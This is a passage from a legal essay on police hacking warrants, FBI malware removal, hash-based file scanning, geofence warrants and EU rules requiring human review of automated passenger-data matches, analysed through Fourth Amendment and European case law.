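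At trial in March 2017, Tippens offered documents from WikiLeaks that he said showed the government could hack a computer without leaving a trace. Bryan excluded them because the government said they were classified, then dismissed two of the three charges. He wrote in the court's *Order on Government's Motion Seeking Clarification* (2017) that the government might have misstated the code's relevance to Tippens's theory, and that a defendant should not have to take the government's word. Nobody showed that the Playpen tool had exceeded its list or planted anything, but outsiders had no way to rule out either possibility.

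### The new Rule 41

Since a change that took effect in December 2016, Rule 41 has allowed a magistrate judge in a district where activities related to a crime may have occurred to authorise a remote search inside or outside that district in two situations. The first, quoted in slides that the FBI (2020) released, is when someone has concealed a computer's location "through technological means", such as by using Tor. The second is when an investigation concerns damaged computers in at least five districts.

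The committee that drafted the second provision was thinking of botnets, which are networks of infected computers that criminals control without the owners' knowledge. An FBI affidavit about the KV Botnet quotes the committee as expecting investigators to install software remotely on many victims' computers under one warrant.

The change settled which judge may sign the warrant. It did not limit how many computers a warrant could cover or require anyone outside the police to test the code. Officers must make reasonable efforts to give a copy of the warrant to the person whose property they searched, which is difficult when they know only an IP address.

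### Deleting malware from victims' computers

In early 2021, hackers broke into thousands of email servers that ran Microsoft Exchange and left web shells, small programs that let them return. Many owners removed the shells, but hundreds remained at the end of March. In April, the FBI obtained a 14-day warrant. The FBI's affidavit, attached to the Justice Department's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant* (2021), explains that agents would open each shell with its password, copy it as evidence, and send a command through it that would make the server delete the shell.

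The warrant listed the shells by file path, so the FBI again had a fixed list to follow. It removed the shells from hundreds of computers, but the Justice Department (2021) warned owners that the FBI had not repaired the flaw that let the hackers in or looked for other malware they might have installed.

Qakbot, a botnet that criminals used to spread ransomware, required a more elaborate operation. According to the warrant application that the Justice Department (2023) published, Qakbot had infected about 700,000 computers worldwide, including 200,000 in the United States. The FBI had got into the administrators' computers and obtained their encryption keys. It planned to replace software on the infected computers that relayed the botnet's traffic, so that messages would go to an FBI server.

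Infected computers checked in every one to four minutes, and the FBI server would send each one a command to download an uninstaller the bureau had written. No agent had to choose the computers one by one. The warrant let the FBI take encryption keys, server lists, IP addresses and routing information, but barred it from collecting the content of communications.

Chinese state-backed hackers used malware called PlugX to steal files. The malware had a built-in self-delete command. French police had gained access to the server that controlled PlugX, and with their help the FBI could get each infected computer's IP address and send the command to those in the United States. The Justice Department reported in January 2025 that the operation had removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks under nine successive warrants.

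Because the FBI had to keep applying for new warrants, the judges had some of the leverage that the intelligence court had over the NSA. In its *Affidavit in Support of an Application* for the ninth warrant, the FBI said that agents had sent the command to thousands of IP addresses, with a "consistent rate of disinfection", but did not say whether the command had ever failed or caused trouble.

The FBI has carried out at least two more such operations in 2026. In April, the Justice Department announced that the bureau had sent commands to home and small-office routers in more than 23 states that Russian military intelligence had hijacked. The commands collected evidence about the hackers, restored legitimate settings and blocked their way back in. Owners could undo the changes with a factory reset. In November, officials removed the Gootloader malware from over 100 servers and seized internet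 domains criminals had used to control it, according to the Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026).

These warrants rest on the legal theory that deleting malware "seizes" an instrument of crime. In the KV Botnet case, the FBI argued that the owners' innocence did not matter because courts have long allowed police to search an innocent person's property for evidence. That is true, but an officer who takes a document from a newspaper's office does not usually alter the equipment there. The FBI's promise not to read private files does not address the greater danger in these operations, which is that the FBI breaks something.

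The FBI's main safeguard is testing, which it mostly does itself. It tried the Exchange command on one of its own servers and briefed an outside expert. It reviewed the source code of the Qakbot uninstaller, and it tested the KV Botnet commands on every type of Cisco and NetGear router it had found in that botnet. For the 2026 router operation, it also had help from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre. But in the affidavits, agents give the judge the FBI's conclusions in a few sentences, without the test results. None of these documents mentions the FBI damaging a computer, but agents wrote the affidavits before or during the operations, and owners might have noticed problems later.

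### Suppression and good faith

When police obtain evidence through an unconstitutional search, a court can suppress it, so prosecutors can't use it to prove their case at trial. The Supreme Court treats suppression mainly as a way to deter police misconduct. In *United States v. Leon* (1984), it created the good-faith exception, which lets prosecutors use the evidence if officers reasonably relied on a warrant later found invalid.

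That exception saved most of the Playpen prosecutions. Welty counts four federal appeals courts that applied it to the warrant, and the Third Circuit also refused to suppress the evidence. In January 2016, a few weeks before he first ordered the government to disclose the code, Bryan had also found that the FBI acted in good faith. He decided that the breach of Rule 41 was not deliberate and had not harmed Michaud's case.

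Michaud had some evidence that the FBI knew Rule 41 didn't allow the search. A magistrate in Nebraska had refused an application to search "Nebraska and elsewhere", and the government had argued that the rule needed changing. *Government Hacking* cites a letter that the Justice Department sent to the rules committee in 2013, well over a year before the Playpen warrant. Bryan replied that the law was unsettled and that reasonable people could disagree about how flexible the old rule was. The FBI had also shown the words "wherever located" to the judge who issued the warrant, as police are supposed to do when they are unsure.

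In two other Supreme Court cases, the mistake was in a computer record. Police in Phoenix stopped Isaac Evans in 1991 for driving the wrong way down a one-way street. The computer in the patrol car showed a warrant for his arrest, so they arrested him and found marijuana. A court had cancelled the warrant 17 days earlier. In *Arizona v. Evans* (1995) the Supreme Court allowed the evidence because court staff had made the mistake. It reasoned that suppressing evidence was unlikely to make court staff more careful, since they had no stake in whether prosecutions succeeded.

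*Herring v. United States* (2009) went further because the faulty record was kept by the police. An investigator in Alabama asked a neighbouring sheriff's office whether there was a warrant for Bennie Dean Herring, and its computer showed one. Officers arrested him and found methamphetamine and a pistol. Within about 15 minutes, the office called back to say the warrant had been withdrawn five months earlier. The Court admitted the evidence by five votes to four. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that suppression is for deliberate, reckless or grossly negligent conduct, and sometimes for "recurring or systemic negligence".

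### Do the police have a reason to prevent software errors?

If a programming mistake had made the Playpen code also copy each user's browsing history, *Leon* would not obviously help the prosecution, since it protects officers who rely on a judge's mistake and assumes that they kept to the warrant. Prosecutors would turn to *Herring* and argue that the agents had reasonably trusted a tested tool. They might well win the first time, but probably not if the FBI knew about the fault and used the code again.

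The argument for this approach is that an agent can't see a bug in a program someone else wrote, so suppressing the evidence would not make him more careful, and it might free a man who had abused children. *Herring* also leaves suppression possible in some cases, because Roberts accepted that it could be reckless to rely on a records system with proven, widespread errors. And the FBI has other reasons to test its software. A judge who learned that one of its uninstallers had wrecked a hospital's server would think hard before signing the next warrant.

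Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who dissented in *Herring*, expected a police department that lost cases over bad records to keep better ones, just as a company that has to pay for its workers' negligence will train and supervise them. She also doubted that a poor defendant could ever prove that a department's errors were systemic.

Her argument is stronger for software than it was for a sheriff's files, because one developer can correct a fault that would otherwise affect thousands of searches. Even a modest incentive could therefore prevent a lot of harm. Proof is also harder to get. A defendant would need logs, test results and perhaps source code, and in Michaud's case the government refused to show the full code even to an expert with a security clearance. Under *Herring*, a police force that never measures its tool's error rate is harder to call reckless, because finding a high rate would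 create evidence against it. The penalty is usually small because courts tend to suppress only the items outside the warrant, which police had no right to take.

Secrecy hurt the government's cases more than breaking Rule 41 did. The government lost the evidence against Michaud because it would not show the defence the full code, and two of the charges against Tippens because it withheld classified material. That gives the FBI a reason to build tools it is willing to disclose, but it could also take fewer cases to court. Defence lawyers seldom get to question anyone about intelligence work, and RAND's *The Future of Cyber Investigations at the FBI Is Unclear* (2016) warned that Bryan's ruling might affect how far the bureau emphasises law enforcement over intelligence gathering.

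Suppression of evidence does not help the owners of computers the FBI has cleaned, because they are not on trial. If an uninstaller deleted the wrong file, the owner would have to learn that the FBI had accessed the computer before they could do anything about it. In the PlugX and KV Botnet operations, owners would find out only if their internet provider passed on the FBI's message or they came across a notice on a government website.

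## File matching and location sweeps: is it a search if only a machine looks?

The FBI's Playpen code sent back seven pieces of information from every computer it reached. In *Code v2*, the law professor Lessig (2006) imagined a program that would send back almost nothing. In his example, the FBI is looking for a classified NSA document that nobody may possess without clearance. The FBI releases a worm, a program that spreads by itself from computer to computer, and the worm scans each computer's whole disk for the document. If it finds the document, it notifies the FBI. Otherwise it erases itself. The owners never notice, and no person sees anything else on their disks.

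Lessig thinks this case is harder than it first appears. The worm searches everyone without suspicion, as British officers with general warrants once did. But it doesn't break down doors or read letters, and he writes that "the innocent have nothing to fear". In 1791 a search without suspicion always burdened people too, so the framers of the Fourth Amendment never had to say whether they objected to the lack of suspicion or to the burden. Lessig calls this a "latent ambiguity" and thinks somebody today has to choose.

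American courts have faced this question in two kinds of cases. In the first, technology companies compare their users' files with lists of known child abuse images and report the matches, which reach the police. The second involves location records, which Google could sweep until 2025 to tell police which users' phones had been near a crime.

### How a program recognises a file

A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. *United States v. Maher*, a 2024 appeals court decision, quotes a definition under which it must be "highly unlikely" that different data will produce the same string. In exact matching, a program calculates the hash of each file and looks it up in a list of hashes of known files. Identical copies always have the same hash, even if their filenames differ, but changing a single pixel in an image produces a completely different hash.

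Exact matching almost never goes wrong by chance. MD5, an old but common method, produces values 128 bits long, so there are 2^128 of them, or about 3.4 × 10^38. If a program compares *N* different files with a list of *m* hashes, the expected number of accidental matches is

*Nm* / 2^128

For a trillion files and a list of ten million MD5 hashes, the chance of an accidental match is about 3 × 10^-20. People can deliberately build two files with the same MD5 hash, which is one reason to use newer methods. A mistake in the list is more likely than an accidental match. If someone adds a lawful photograph by mistake, the program will flag every exact copy of it. Exact matching also misses a great deal, since a suspect can defeat it by cropping a picture.

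Perceptual matching is meant to catch altered copies. The program reduces a picture to a fingerprint of its visual pattern, so that similar pictures have similar fingerprints, and reports a match when two fingerprints are close enough. Microsoft's PhotoDNA works this way, as did NeuralHash, which Apple planned to run on photographs users uploaded to its cloud storage, but Apple dropped the plan after criticism. Somebody has to choose how close the fingerprints must be, and a looser threshold catches more altered copies but also more innocent pictures. Within two weeks of Apple's announcement in August 2021, programmers had extracted NeuralHash from Apple's software and produced unrelated pictures that it matched.

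Suppose a perceptual matcher wrongly flags one innocent picture in a million, and a company runs it on 100 million customers with 10,000 pictures each. The average customer would have 0.01 false matches, and about 1% of customers, or a million people, would have at least one. The company could act only on accounts with several matches. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least *k* false matches is roughly 0.01^*k* / *k*!, so about 5,000 customers would have two or more and only about 17 would have three or more. But the errors would not be fully independent, because a family's 30 pictures of the same paddling pool look much alike. Requiring three matches would also miss anyone who has only one or two illegal images.

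### The argument that a perfect scan is no search

In *United States v. Place* (1983), the Supreme Court said that letting a trained dog sniff a traveller's luggage at an airport was not a search. It applied the same reasoning in *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), when police walked a dog around a car they had stopped for speeding. Adapted to Lessig's worm, the argument runs as follows:

1. The government conducts a search only when it intrudes on a legitimate expectation of privacy.
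2. Nobody has a legitimate expectation of privacy in contraband, meaning things that it is illegal to possess.
3. The scan tells police whether contraband is present and nothing else.
4. Whatever the program reads but does not report stays private.
5. So the scan is not a search, and police need neither a warrant nor any suspicion to run it.

The first premise is incomplete. In *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), police took a drug dog onto a man's front porch, and the Supreme Court held that this was a search because they had entered his property to use the dog. Lessig's worm has to get into the computer, and the Yale article on government hacking argued that breaking into a computer is inherently a search. So using the worm would probably count as a search today, however little it reported. The argument works better for files on a company's servers, because the company already has access to them.

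The second premise holds for child abuse images, and Lessig stipulates that it holds for the NSA document. But most evidence is legal to possess, such as a receipt for a crowbar or a phone that recorded its position outside a bank. The dog-sniff cases therefore do not support a scan for ordinary evidence, no matter how accurate or discreet the scan is.

Critics of the third premise point to errors. Justice David Souter, dissenting in *Caballes*, called the infallible dog a legal fiction and cited research in which dogs gave false alerts 12.5% to 60% of the time in tests. Exact file matching is far more accurate, but software that looks for suspicious patterns may not be. A student article in the *Harvard Law Review*, *Data Mining, Dog Sniffs, and the Fourth Amendment* (2014), opens with a program that flags someone for buying fertiliser and a large truck and emailing an address in Lebanon.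 A government agent then goes through the person's bank records, purchases, web history and contacts, and concludes that they were asking an uncle for advice about a farm. The program itself revealed very little, and most of the harm came from the search that its alert prompted.

A change in the list of targets is harder to deal with. The worm that looks for an NSA document will also look for a protest leaflet if someone adds one line to its list, with no change to the code. A hash doesn't reveal what is in the file, so a judge could read the entire list without noticing the addition. Once the list contains one lawful file, the third premise is false and the scan is a search on the argument's own terms. A court that accepted the argument would therefore need someone trustworthy to compare the list with the actual files, and to do so again after every change. The dog-sniff cases don't provide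 for such a check, because police can't quickly retrain a drug dog to find pamphlets.

The objection from scale, unlike the others, accepts all the premises. If one scan is not a search, then a hundred million scans are not searches either. Justice William Brennan anticipated this problem in a 1984 dissent, which is the starting point of *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (Bambauer, 2024). He imagined a device that could detect cocaine from outside a building, and wrote that, on the majority's reasoning, police could cruise through a neighbourhood and identify every home that contained the drug.

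Lessig (1996), in *Reading the Constitution in Cyberspace*, suggests why scale might matter. People's privacy used to depend on both legal and technical limits. Police needed a warrant to enter a house, and they could not see through its walls. If technology removes the technical limits and the law stays the same, people lose protection even though no court has changed a rule. Ferguson (2024) wants courts to treat digital rummaging as a constitutional harm in its own right, both a search and an unreasonable one. That would settle the worm case, but it would also require courts to distinguish a computer's rummaging from a simple lookup.

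### Does it matter that no person looked?

Scholars disagree less than one might expect about the fourth premise, which concerns what the program reads and does not report. Tokson's *Automation and the Fourth Amendment*, from 2011, argues that people lose no privacy that the law should recognise when their information is exposed only to automated systems. Tokson also found, from evidence on how internet users behave, that they distinguish sharply between disclosure to a machine and disclosure to a person.

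Tokson wanted to protect people from the government. Under the third-party doctrine, someone who voluntarily gives information to a business usually loses Fourth Amendment protection for it. If passing messages through an email provider's software doesn't count as disclosing them to anyone, the customer keeps her rights. But the same premise could help the police. If a company's program can scan her email without any loss of privacy, it is not obvious why a police program that scans it and reports nothing should be different.

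Kerr's *Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) proposes a test for scans of large databases. Courts have disagreed over whether to measure such a search by the size of the database, the filter setting or the output. Kerr would rely mainly on the filter setting and ask what information the scan exposes to human observation, "expressly or implicitly". Even an empty result can expose information implicitly. If police ask a phone company which customers visited a certain clinic on Tuesday and the answer is none, they have learned something about every customer.

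In an arson case described in Bambauer's article, investigators thought one group had set six fires and obtained a warrant for Google's records of phones near the scenes. They could have asked only for phones that had been near more than one fire, which would have searched the same data but returned records on far fewer innocent people. A test based on the size of the database would treat both requests alike, which seems wrong.

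Kerr's approach assumes that people cannot see what the filter leaves out. That assumption is fair when Google runs the filter on its own servers and sends police a short list, but it was a poor one in the baseball case, where the agent had the complete spreadsheet and scrolled across it. A court that adopted the test would therefore also have to ask who holds the unfiltered data.

Bambauer goes further and thinks that privacy is the wrong concern. She defines a filtered dragnet as a tool that gives police a person's data only if it matches details unique to a crime, so the person has very probably committed a crime. Even then, police get only the relevant data. She concedes that most current tools don't meet this standard. But she argues that a tool that does meet it exposes fewer innocent people and solves more crimes than ordinary detective work, and that banning it would be irresponsible.

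Bambauer worries that such tools would work too well. American criminal law punishes many minor acts harshly, and people put up with this partly because police rarely catch anyone. With near-perfect detection, officials could choose whom to prosecute from almost the entire population. She wants courts to require even-handed use of these tools and to permit arrests only for conduct bad enough to deserve imprisonment. She calls the plan "almost embarrassingly" ambitious, and courts are unlikely to reform criminal law on that scale. But her account of the problem explains better than the privacy theories do why a flawless worm would still be alarming. A government that chose which homes to scan, or which documents to forbid, could use the worm against its opponents even if the worm never made a mistake.

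### When police open a file that nobody has looked at

The file-matching cases mostly concern what happens after software flags a file, when a police officer opens it. American law requires companies to report apparent child abuse images they discover. It does not require them to look for such images, but many companies scan for them anyway. Reports go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which forwards them to police.

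The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government and those acting for it. If a private company searches a customer's files on its own initiative, police may repeat that search, but they need a warrant to go significantly further. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), where employees of a delivery firm had opened a damaged parcel and found white powder. In newer cases, it is hard to say what a company has already "seen" when only its software examined the file.

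*United States v. Crist* (2008) is the case closest to Lessig's worm because the police did the hashing themselves. After a tenant in Pennsylvania fell behind with his rent, his landlord had his belongings cleared out. A man who acquired the computer opened a few videos, saw child abuse and called the police. State investigators copied the drive without a warrant, calculated a hash for every file on it and compared the hashes with a list of known images. A federal trial court held that the hashing was itself a search. The hashing had examined the entire drive, while the man had opened only a few files. The court suppressed the evidence.

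In *United States v. Reddick* (2018), PhotoDNA matched files that a Texas man had uploaded to Microsoft's cloud storage. So far as the opinion shows, a police detective was the first person to open them. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that he did not need a warrant. He already knew from the match what the files almost certainly were, and opening them merely confirmed it, much as a chemical test had confirmed what the powder was in *Jacobsen*.

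The Sixth Circuit agreed in *United States v. Miller* (2020). Google's software had matched two files in a Kentucky man's email account, and nobody at Google or the clearing house opened them before a detective did. The court asked whether the detective had been virtually certain of what he would find, and decided that he had. It relied on the trial court's finding that hash matching is highly reliable, which Miller had not challenged.

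*United States v. Wilson* (2021) reached the opposite result on similar facts. Google reported four images attached to emails, which neither its staff nor the clearing house had opened. An agent in San Diego looked at them without a warrant and then used what he saw to get one. The Ninth Circuit threw out the conviction, holding that the agent had gone beyond Google's search because Google's report gave only a general label, while he learned exactly what the pictures showed.

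In *Maher*, the Second Circuit held that Maher kept his rights in his own file even though a Google worker had looked at another copy of the image before adding its hash to the list. The court said that police who opened Maher's file "learned more than the hash value". Prosecutors could still use the evidence under the good-faith exception.

The four appeals courts are evenly split. *Miller* has the better account of what an exact match proves. If two files are identical and a competent person has seen one of them, looking at the other adds little information. But Miller's judges had to take the reliability of Google's system largely on trust, and a perceptual match shows only that two pictures are similar. *Wilson* and *Maher* require a warrant, which should be easy for the police to get if the match is reliable. Applying for one lets a judge ask how the matching works before anybody opens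 the file. In these cases human inspection is the intrusion, whereas European law on air passenger data requires a person to check each match as a protection.

None of the four appeals courts had to decide whether scanning everybody else's files was a search, because the companies had scanned voluntarily. Courts can't avoid the question on that ground when a court order makes a company run the scan.

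### Nineteen phones near a credit union

On 20 May 2019 a man with a gun robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. He seemed, from camera footage and witness accounts, to be talking on a mobile phone as he approached, but police had no suspect. They obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify the phones inside a virtual boundary at a particular time. Google received its first such warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020, according to the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026).

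Google could answer because over 500 million people had turned on Location History, a service that recorded the position of a phone about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres. It kept all these records in one central repository. Google and law enforcement officials had worked out a procedure with three steps, which the warrant followed:

| Step | What police asked for | People covered |
|---|---|---|
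| 1 | Locations, without names, of all phones within 150 metres of the credit union from 4:20 to 5:20 pm | 19 |
| 2 | Locations of selected phones from 3:50 to 5:50 pm, inside and outside the boundary, still without names | 9 |
| 3 | Names, email addresses and phone numbers for a smaller selection | 3 |

One of the three was Okello Chatrie. His phone had entered the area about ten minutes before the robbery and left for a residential neighbourhood straight afterwards.

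The first step had clear limits of a circle and an hour. At the later steps, officers had to decide whose movements fitted the crime, and the warrant's only guidance was that they would "attempt to narrow down the list". Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson pointed out in a concurring opinion that officers had first asked for further data and account information on all 19 people. Nothing in the warrant prevented this, and they narrowed the list because Google insisted. For three of the nine people left, the data showed trips to and from places such as homes, a school and a hospital.

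The Court ruled on 29 June 2026, by six votes to three, that police had conducted a search when they acquired Chatrie's location data. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of the six, held that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in records of where their phones have been, even when a company holds the records and police obtain only two hours of them. She rejected the government's argument that two hours reveal little, because one trip to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic can reveal a lot, and a two-hour limit barely restricts police who can choose any two hours from a complete record. She also refused to apply the third-party doctrine, because people who use ordinary phone services are not sharing their movements in any normal sense.

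Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, thought that Chatrie had voluntarily given Google the information and that the amount was too small to matter. He also argued that police never accessed Google's files, because they received only a spreadsheet of historical facts that Google had made from those files. He came close to saying that whether a search occurred depends only on the output police receive.

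The majority did not decide whether Google's automated sweep of all the other accounts was a search. Kerr had written in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Final Version, "Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment"* (2026) that one of the easier ways to resolve the case would be to settle how warrants apply to scans of large databases. The justices left that open. Only Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, directly addressed whether the sweep was a search. He regarded the location records as Chatrie's property and wrote that the government had searched them when it "compelled Google to rummage through" them at the first step. On his view, an automated scan is a search, at least if the government orders it and the data belong to the person who objects.

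Both sides can draw on Kagan's opinion. She wrote that whether something is a search "does not depend on what it finds", which seems to defeat the contraband-only argument. But she was answering the government's point that Chatrie had happened not to go home during the two hours. The dog-sniff cases rest on what a dog is *able* to reveal, and her opinion never mentions *Place* or *Caballes*. Her warning about a "virtual panopticon" suggests that the government's access to everyone's movements is itself the danger, however little it looks at. But in discussing particularity, she said that courts typically consider how much ground and time a search covers, both of which are filter settings.

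The facts of the case also bear on Bambauer's claim that dragnets can spare the innocent. Before the warrant, investigators looked into two men who had nothing to do with the robbery, one because of a false tip from a former girlfriend and the other because he owned a similar car. Bambauer contrasts them with the 18 innocent people in Google's data and writes that police identified none of the 18 by name. She appears to be wrong on that detail, because the Supreme Court says Google gave police three names. Her comparison still has some force, since 16 of the 18 remained anonymous.

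The justices sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Virginia, to decide whether each step of the warrant met the probable cause and particularity requirements. They also left that court to reconsider whether the officers acted in good faith, which was the trial court's reason for admitting the evidence. Chatrie argues that the first step amounted to a general warrant and that the other two left too much to the officers' discretion. Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have held that at least the second and third steps were unconstitutional.

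The answer on the first step depends on how one measures the sweep. In *United States v. Smith* (2024), the Fifth Circuit counted all 592 million accounts that Google had to search and concluded that geofence warrants are general warrants, which no amount of evidence can justify. The same court had found no search in *Reddick* when a detective opened files that only software had examined. On Kerr's approach, the first step would cover a circle 300 metres across for one hour, and the Fourth Circuit would ask whether police had good reason to think the robber's phone was recorded there. A magistrate can answer that question from an affidavit, and it gives police a reason to keep the circle small.

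Google can no longer run these sweeps because in July 2025 it moved Location History from its servers to users' own devices. But police also ask phone companies to list every phone that connected to a given tower, and in a Denver arson case they had Google name the accounts that had searched for the fire's address. These requests also make a company's software go through a great many people's records to find a few.

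## Air passenger data: the European duty to have a person check each match

American courts have not settled whether a scan that no person reads is a search. European law permits automated scans of the booking records that airlines send to the authorities, but a person must review each match before the police or border guards receive it. Screening a passenger requires neither a judge's approval nor any suspicion of her, so legislation sets the limits that a warrant would otherwise set.

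### How the screening works

A passenger name record, or PNR, is the file an airline keeps on a booking. The EU's 2016 PNR Directive lists 19 categories of data that airlines must hand over, including names, itineraries, contact details, means of payment and baggage. Each member state has a Passenger Information Unit that receives the records a day or two before departure. The directive covers flights between the EU and other countries, and member states may extend it to flights within the EU.

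The unit's software compares the records with databases of people and objects that the police are looking for. It can also apply preset criteria, combinations of facts that investigators associate with crime. These are meant to find people the police don't already know about, whom the databases mostly miss. In its review of the directive, the European Commission (2020) gave the examples of a passenger who booked through a travel agency that traffickers use, took a longer and more expensive route than a tourist would choose, or packed luggage that doesn't suit the length of the stay. Verfassungsblog (2023) quotes the Commission describing the criteria as a way to pick out passengers who fit "certain abstract profiles".

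An alert for a named person is close to a bright-line limit. Deciding whether a trip looks like drug smuggling takes judgment, and the preset criteria replace that judgment with facts a program can check, much as the keyword list did in the Colorado Springs case.

Under the directive, the unit's staff must review by hand each match the software reports, and they may pass on the passenger's data only if they confirm the match. Nobody has to review the passengers the software did not flag.

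### Five wrong matches in six

The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged the Belgian law that put the directive into effect, and Belgium's Constitutional Court referred the case to the EU's highest court. In *Ligue des droits humains*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2022) upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. It held that giving a passenger's data to a public authority interferes with her rights, whatever the authority then does with the data. The judges could therefore ask whether a system they called "continuous, untargeted and systematic" was limited to what was strictly necessary, without first deciding whether an unread scan is a "search".

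The Court was troubled by the software's errors. It wrote that at least five out of six people the software identified in 2018 and 2019 turned out on individual review to be false matches. It cited the Commission's review, which reports that the software flagged 0.25% of passengers in 2018 and that the units passed on 0.04%. In 2019 the figures were 0.59% and 0.11%. By those percentages, reviewers rejected about 84% of matches in 2018 and 81% in 2019, so "at least five out of six" is slightly too high for 2019.

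The Commission had cited the same 0.11% as evidence that the system was well targeted, and both readings are fair. For every million passengers in 2019, the software flagged about 5,900, of whom staff passed on 1,100. Wanted people are rare among air passengers, so even a low false positive rate makes most matches wrong. The data are also unverified, and some passengers share a name with someone on a list.

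The Court accepted that the software might also miss dangerous passengers, but it did not find the system useless, because the system had already helped to identify some. It concluded that the system's suitability "essentially depends on the proper functioning" of the human check.

### What the reviewer must do

The Court therefore required member states to give the staff who review matches clear rules and objective criteria, so that people in the same unit treat similar cases alike. A reviewer must check whether the passenger may really be involved in terrorism or serious crime and whether the match results from discrimination. If nothing in the case supports a reasonable suspicion, the unit must not pass it on. When the reviewer's finding differs from the program's, police who receive the case must prefer the reviewer's. The unit must also document both the automated processing and the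 human review so that a supervisor can audit them.

The software's preset criteria must also take account of facts that point to innocence as well as guilt, and staff must revise them regularly to reduce false matches. The Court limited the databases that units may check passengers against to those on people and objects the authorities are seeking. The directive's phrase "relevant databases" might otherwise have let units run passengers' names through intelligence files or commercial data and build a detailed profile of anybody who booked a flight.

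After a flight, the police may ask the unit for a passenger's records, which looks more like an ordinary search. The Court requires a judge or an independent authority to approve these requests in advance, except in urgent cases. In Germany, judges examined and approved 4,247 of them in 2024, according to a government answer to the Bundestag, *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025).

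The Court also ruled that a unit may keep a passenger's data beyond six months only if objective evidence connects the passenger with the fight against terrorism or serious crime. In 2025, Germany's system deleted 585.5 million records at the six-month mark and kept 398,886 with identifying details masked, according to a later answer, the Bundestag's *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026). American police have no comparably clear rule for the leftover data when they copy a phone.

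Other countries have been slower to adapt. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, complained in its *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025) of a "substantial lack of implementation efforts" nearly three years after the judgment.

### Why the Court ruled out self-learning systems

The directive requires the criteria to be "pre-determined". The Court of Justice held that this excludes machine learning systems that can change their own criteria, or the weight they give to each, "without human intervention or review".

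It also gave a practical reason. If nobody can tell why a program flagged a passenger, the human check is pointless because the reviewer has nothing to verify. The passenger also can't show that the program discriminated against her.

These two reasons do not cover the same systems. Developers often train a model and then freeze it, so its learned weights stay the same until someone replaces it. Because a frozen model does not rewrite its criteria, a government could argue that the wording of the ban does not cover it. But freezing a large neural network does not make it easier to interpret, so the argument about opacity still applies in full. A passenger who challenged a frozen model would probably have the stronger case, because the reviewer has to look for reasonable suspicion and discrimination no matter when the software last changed.

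A passenger must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work so that she can decide whether to sue, but the authorities need not show her the criteria at that stage. The European Data Protection Board notes that once she sues, the judge must be able to examine the evidence, the criteria and how the programs work, and so must she, unless state security is at risk. Jay Michaud, the Playpen defendant, would have benefited from this rule, though the government might have invoked the security exception.

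### Is selecting data a "decision"?

The PNR Directive applies only to air travel. The general EU rule for police is Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, also from 2016. It covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect her. Member states must prohibit these decisions unless EU or national law authorises them and provides safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human intervention. Such decisions may be based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, only with suitable protection. Article 11 also bans outright any profiling that uses sensitive data to discriminate.

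Article 11 is weaker than the rule for passenger data. Under it, a national law can allow fully automated decisions, provided that the person affected can get a human to step in. The PNR Directive requires a human to check every match before the data leave the unit, whether or not the passenger asks. The Court of Justice imposed a similar duty in an earlier case about automated analysis of phone traffic and location data.

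An officer could evade the word "solely" by clicking "approve" on every match. Adensamer and Klausner (2021), in *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop*, argue that the person must understand the automated result well enough to meaningfully control it. They give an identity check and the search of a person as examples of steps that software may not order by itself.

It is harder to say whether a program makes a "decision" in this sense when it picks 2,000 messages out of a phone. It seems not to, because the suspect's legal position doesn't change until an officer reads the messages and arrests him. But in a 2023 case about Schufa, a German credit-scoring company, the Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be the decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The court was applying a similar rule in general data protection law. By analogy, a program's selection could count as a decision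 if investigators act on it more or less automatically.

The analogy seems too weak for ordinary sorting, where an officer reads the results and makes up her own mind. It is stronger when a program deletes what it did not select, because an officer who reviews the results later cannot recover a message that might have cleared the suspect. Article 11 does little about over-collection, because a program can read every message on a phone without making a decision about anyone. The Court's other principle, that handing over data is itself an interference and must be strictly necessary, offers more protection.

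### The AI Act and the British alternative

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine suggests. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive that requirement for police and border authorities if it would be disproportionate.

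Article 14 of the AI Act requires a person to check each result only for biometric matches. It also may not apply to every search tool. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that police use to profile people in criminal investigations, but it is unclear whether a program that only sorts files by topic counts. Software that only follows rules written by people is not AI under the Act, so the Act probably doesn't cover many of the preset passenger criteria. The duties for systems on the high-risk list were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed them to 2 December 2027.

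Britain, by contrast, has loosened its rules on automated police decisions. Police previously needed a specific legal basis to let software make a significant decision alone. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally permits such decisions but keeps the tighter restrictions for those that use sensitive data. It treats a decision as solely automated if no human had "meaningful" involvement in it. Police must normally tell the person about the decision and let her contest it and obtain human intervention. They can skip these steps for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but then an officer must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

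The British rule thus allows the human check to come after the decision. That may be enough for a mistaken flag on a file, which an officer can remove, but it is a poor remedy for a mistaken arrest.

### Do reviewers catch the errors?

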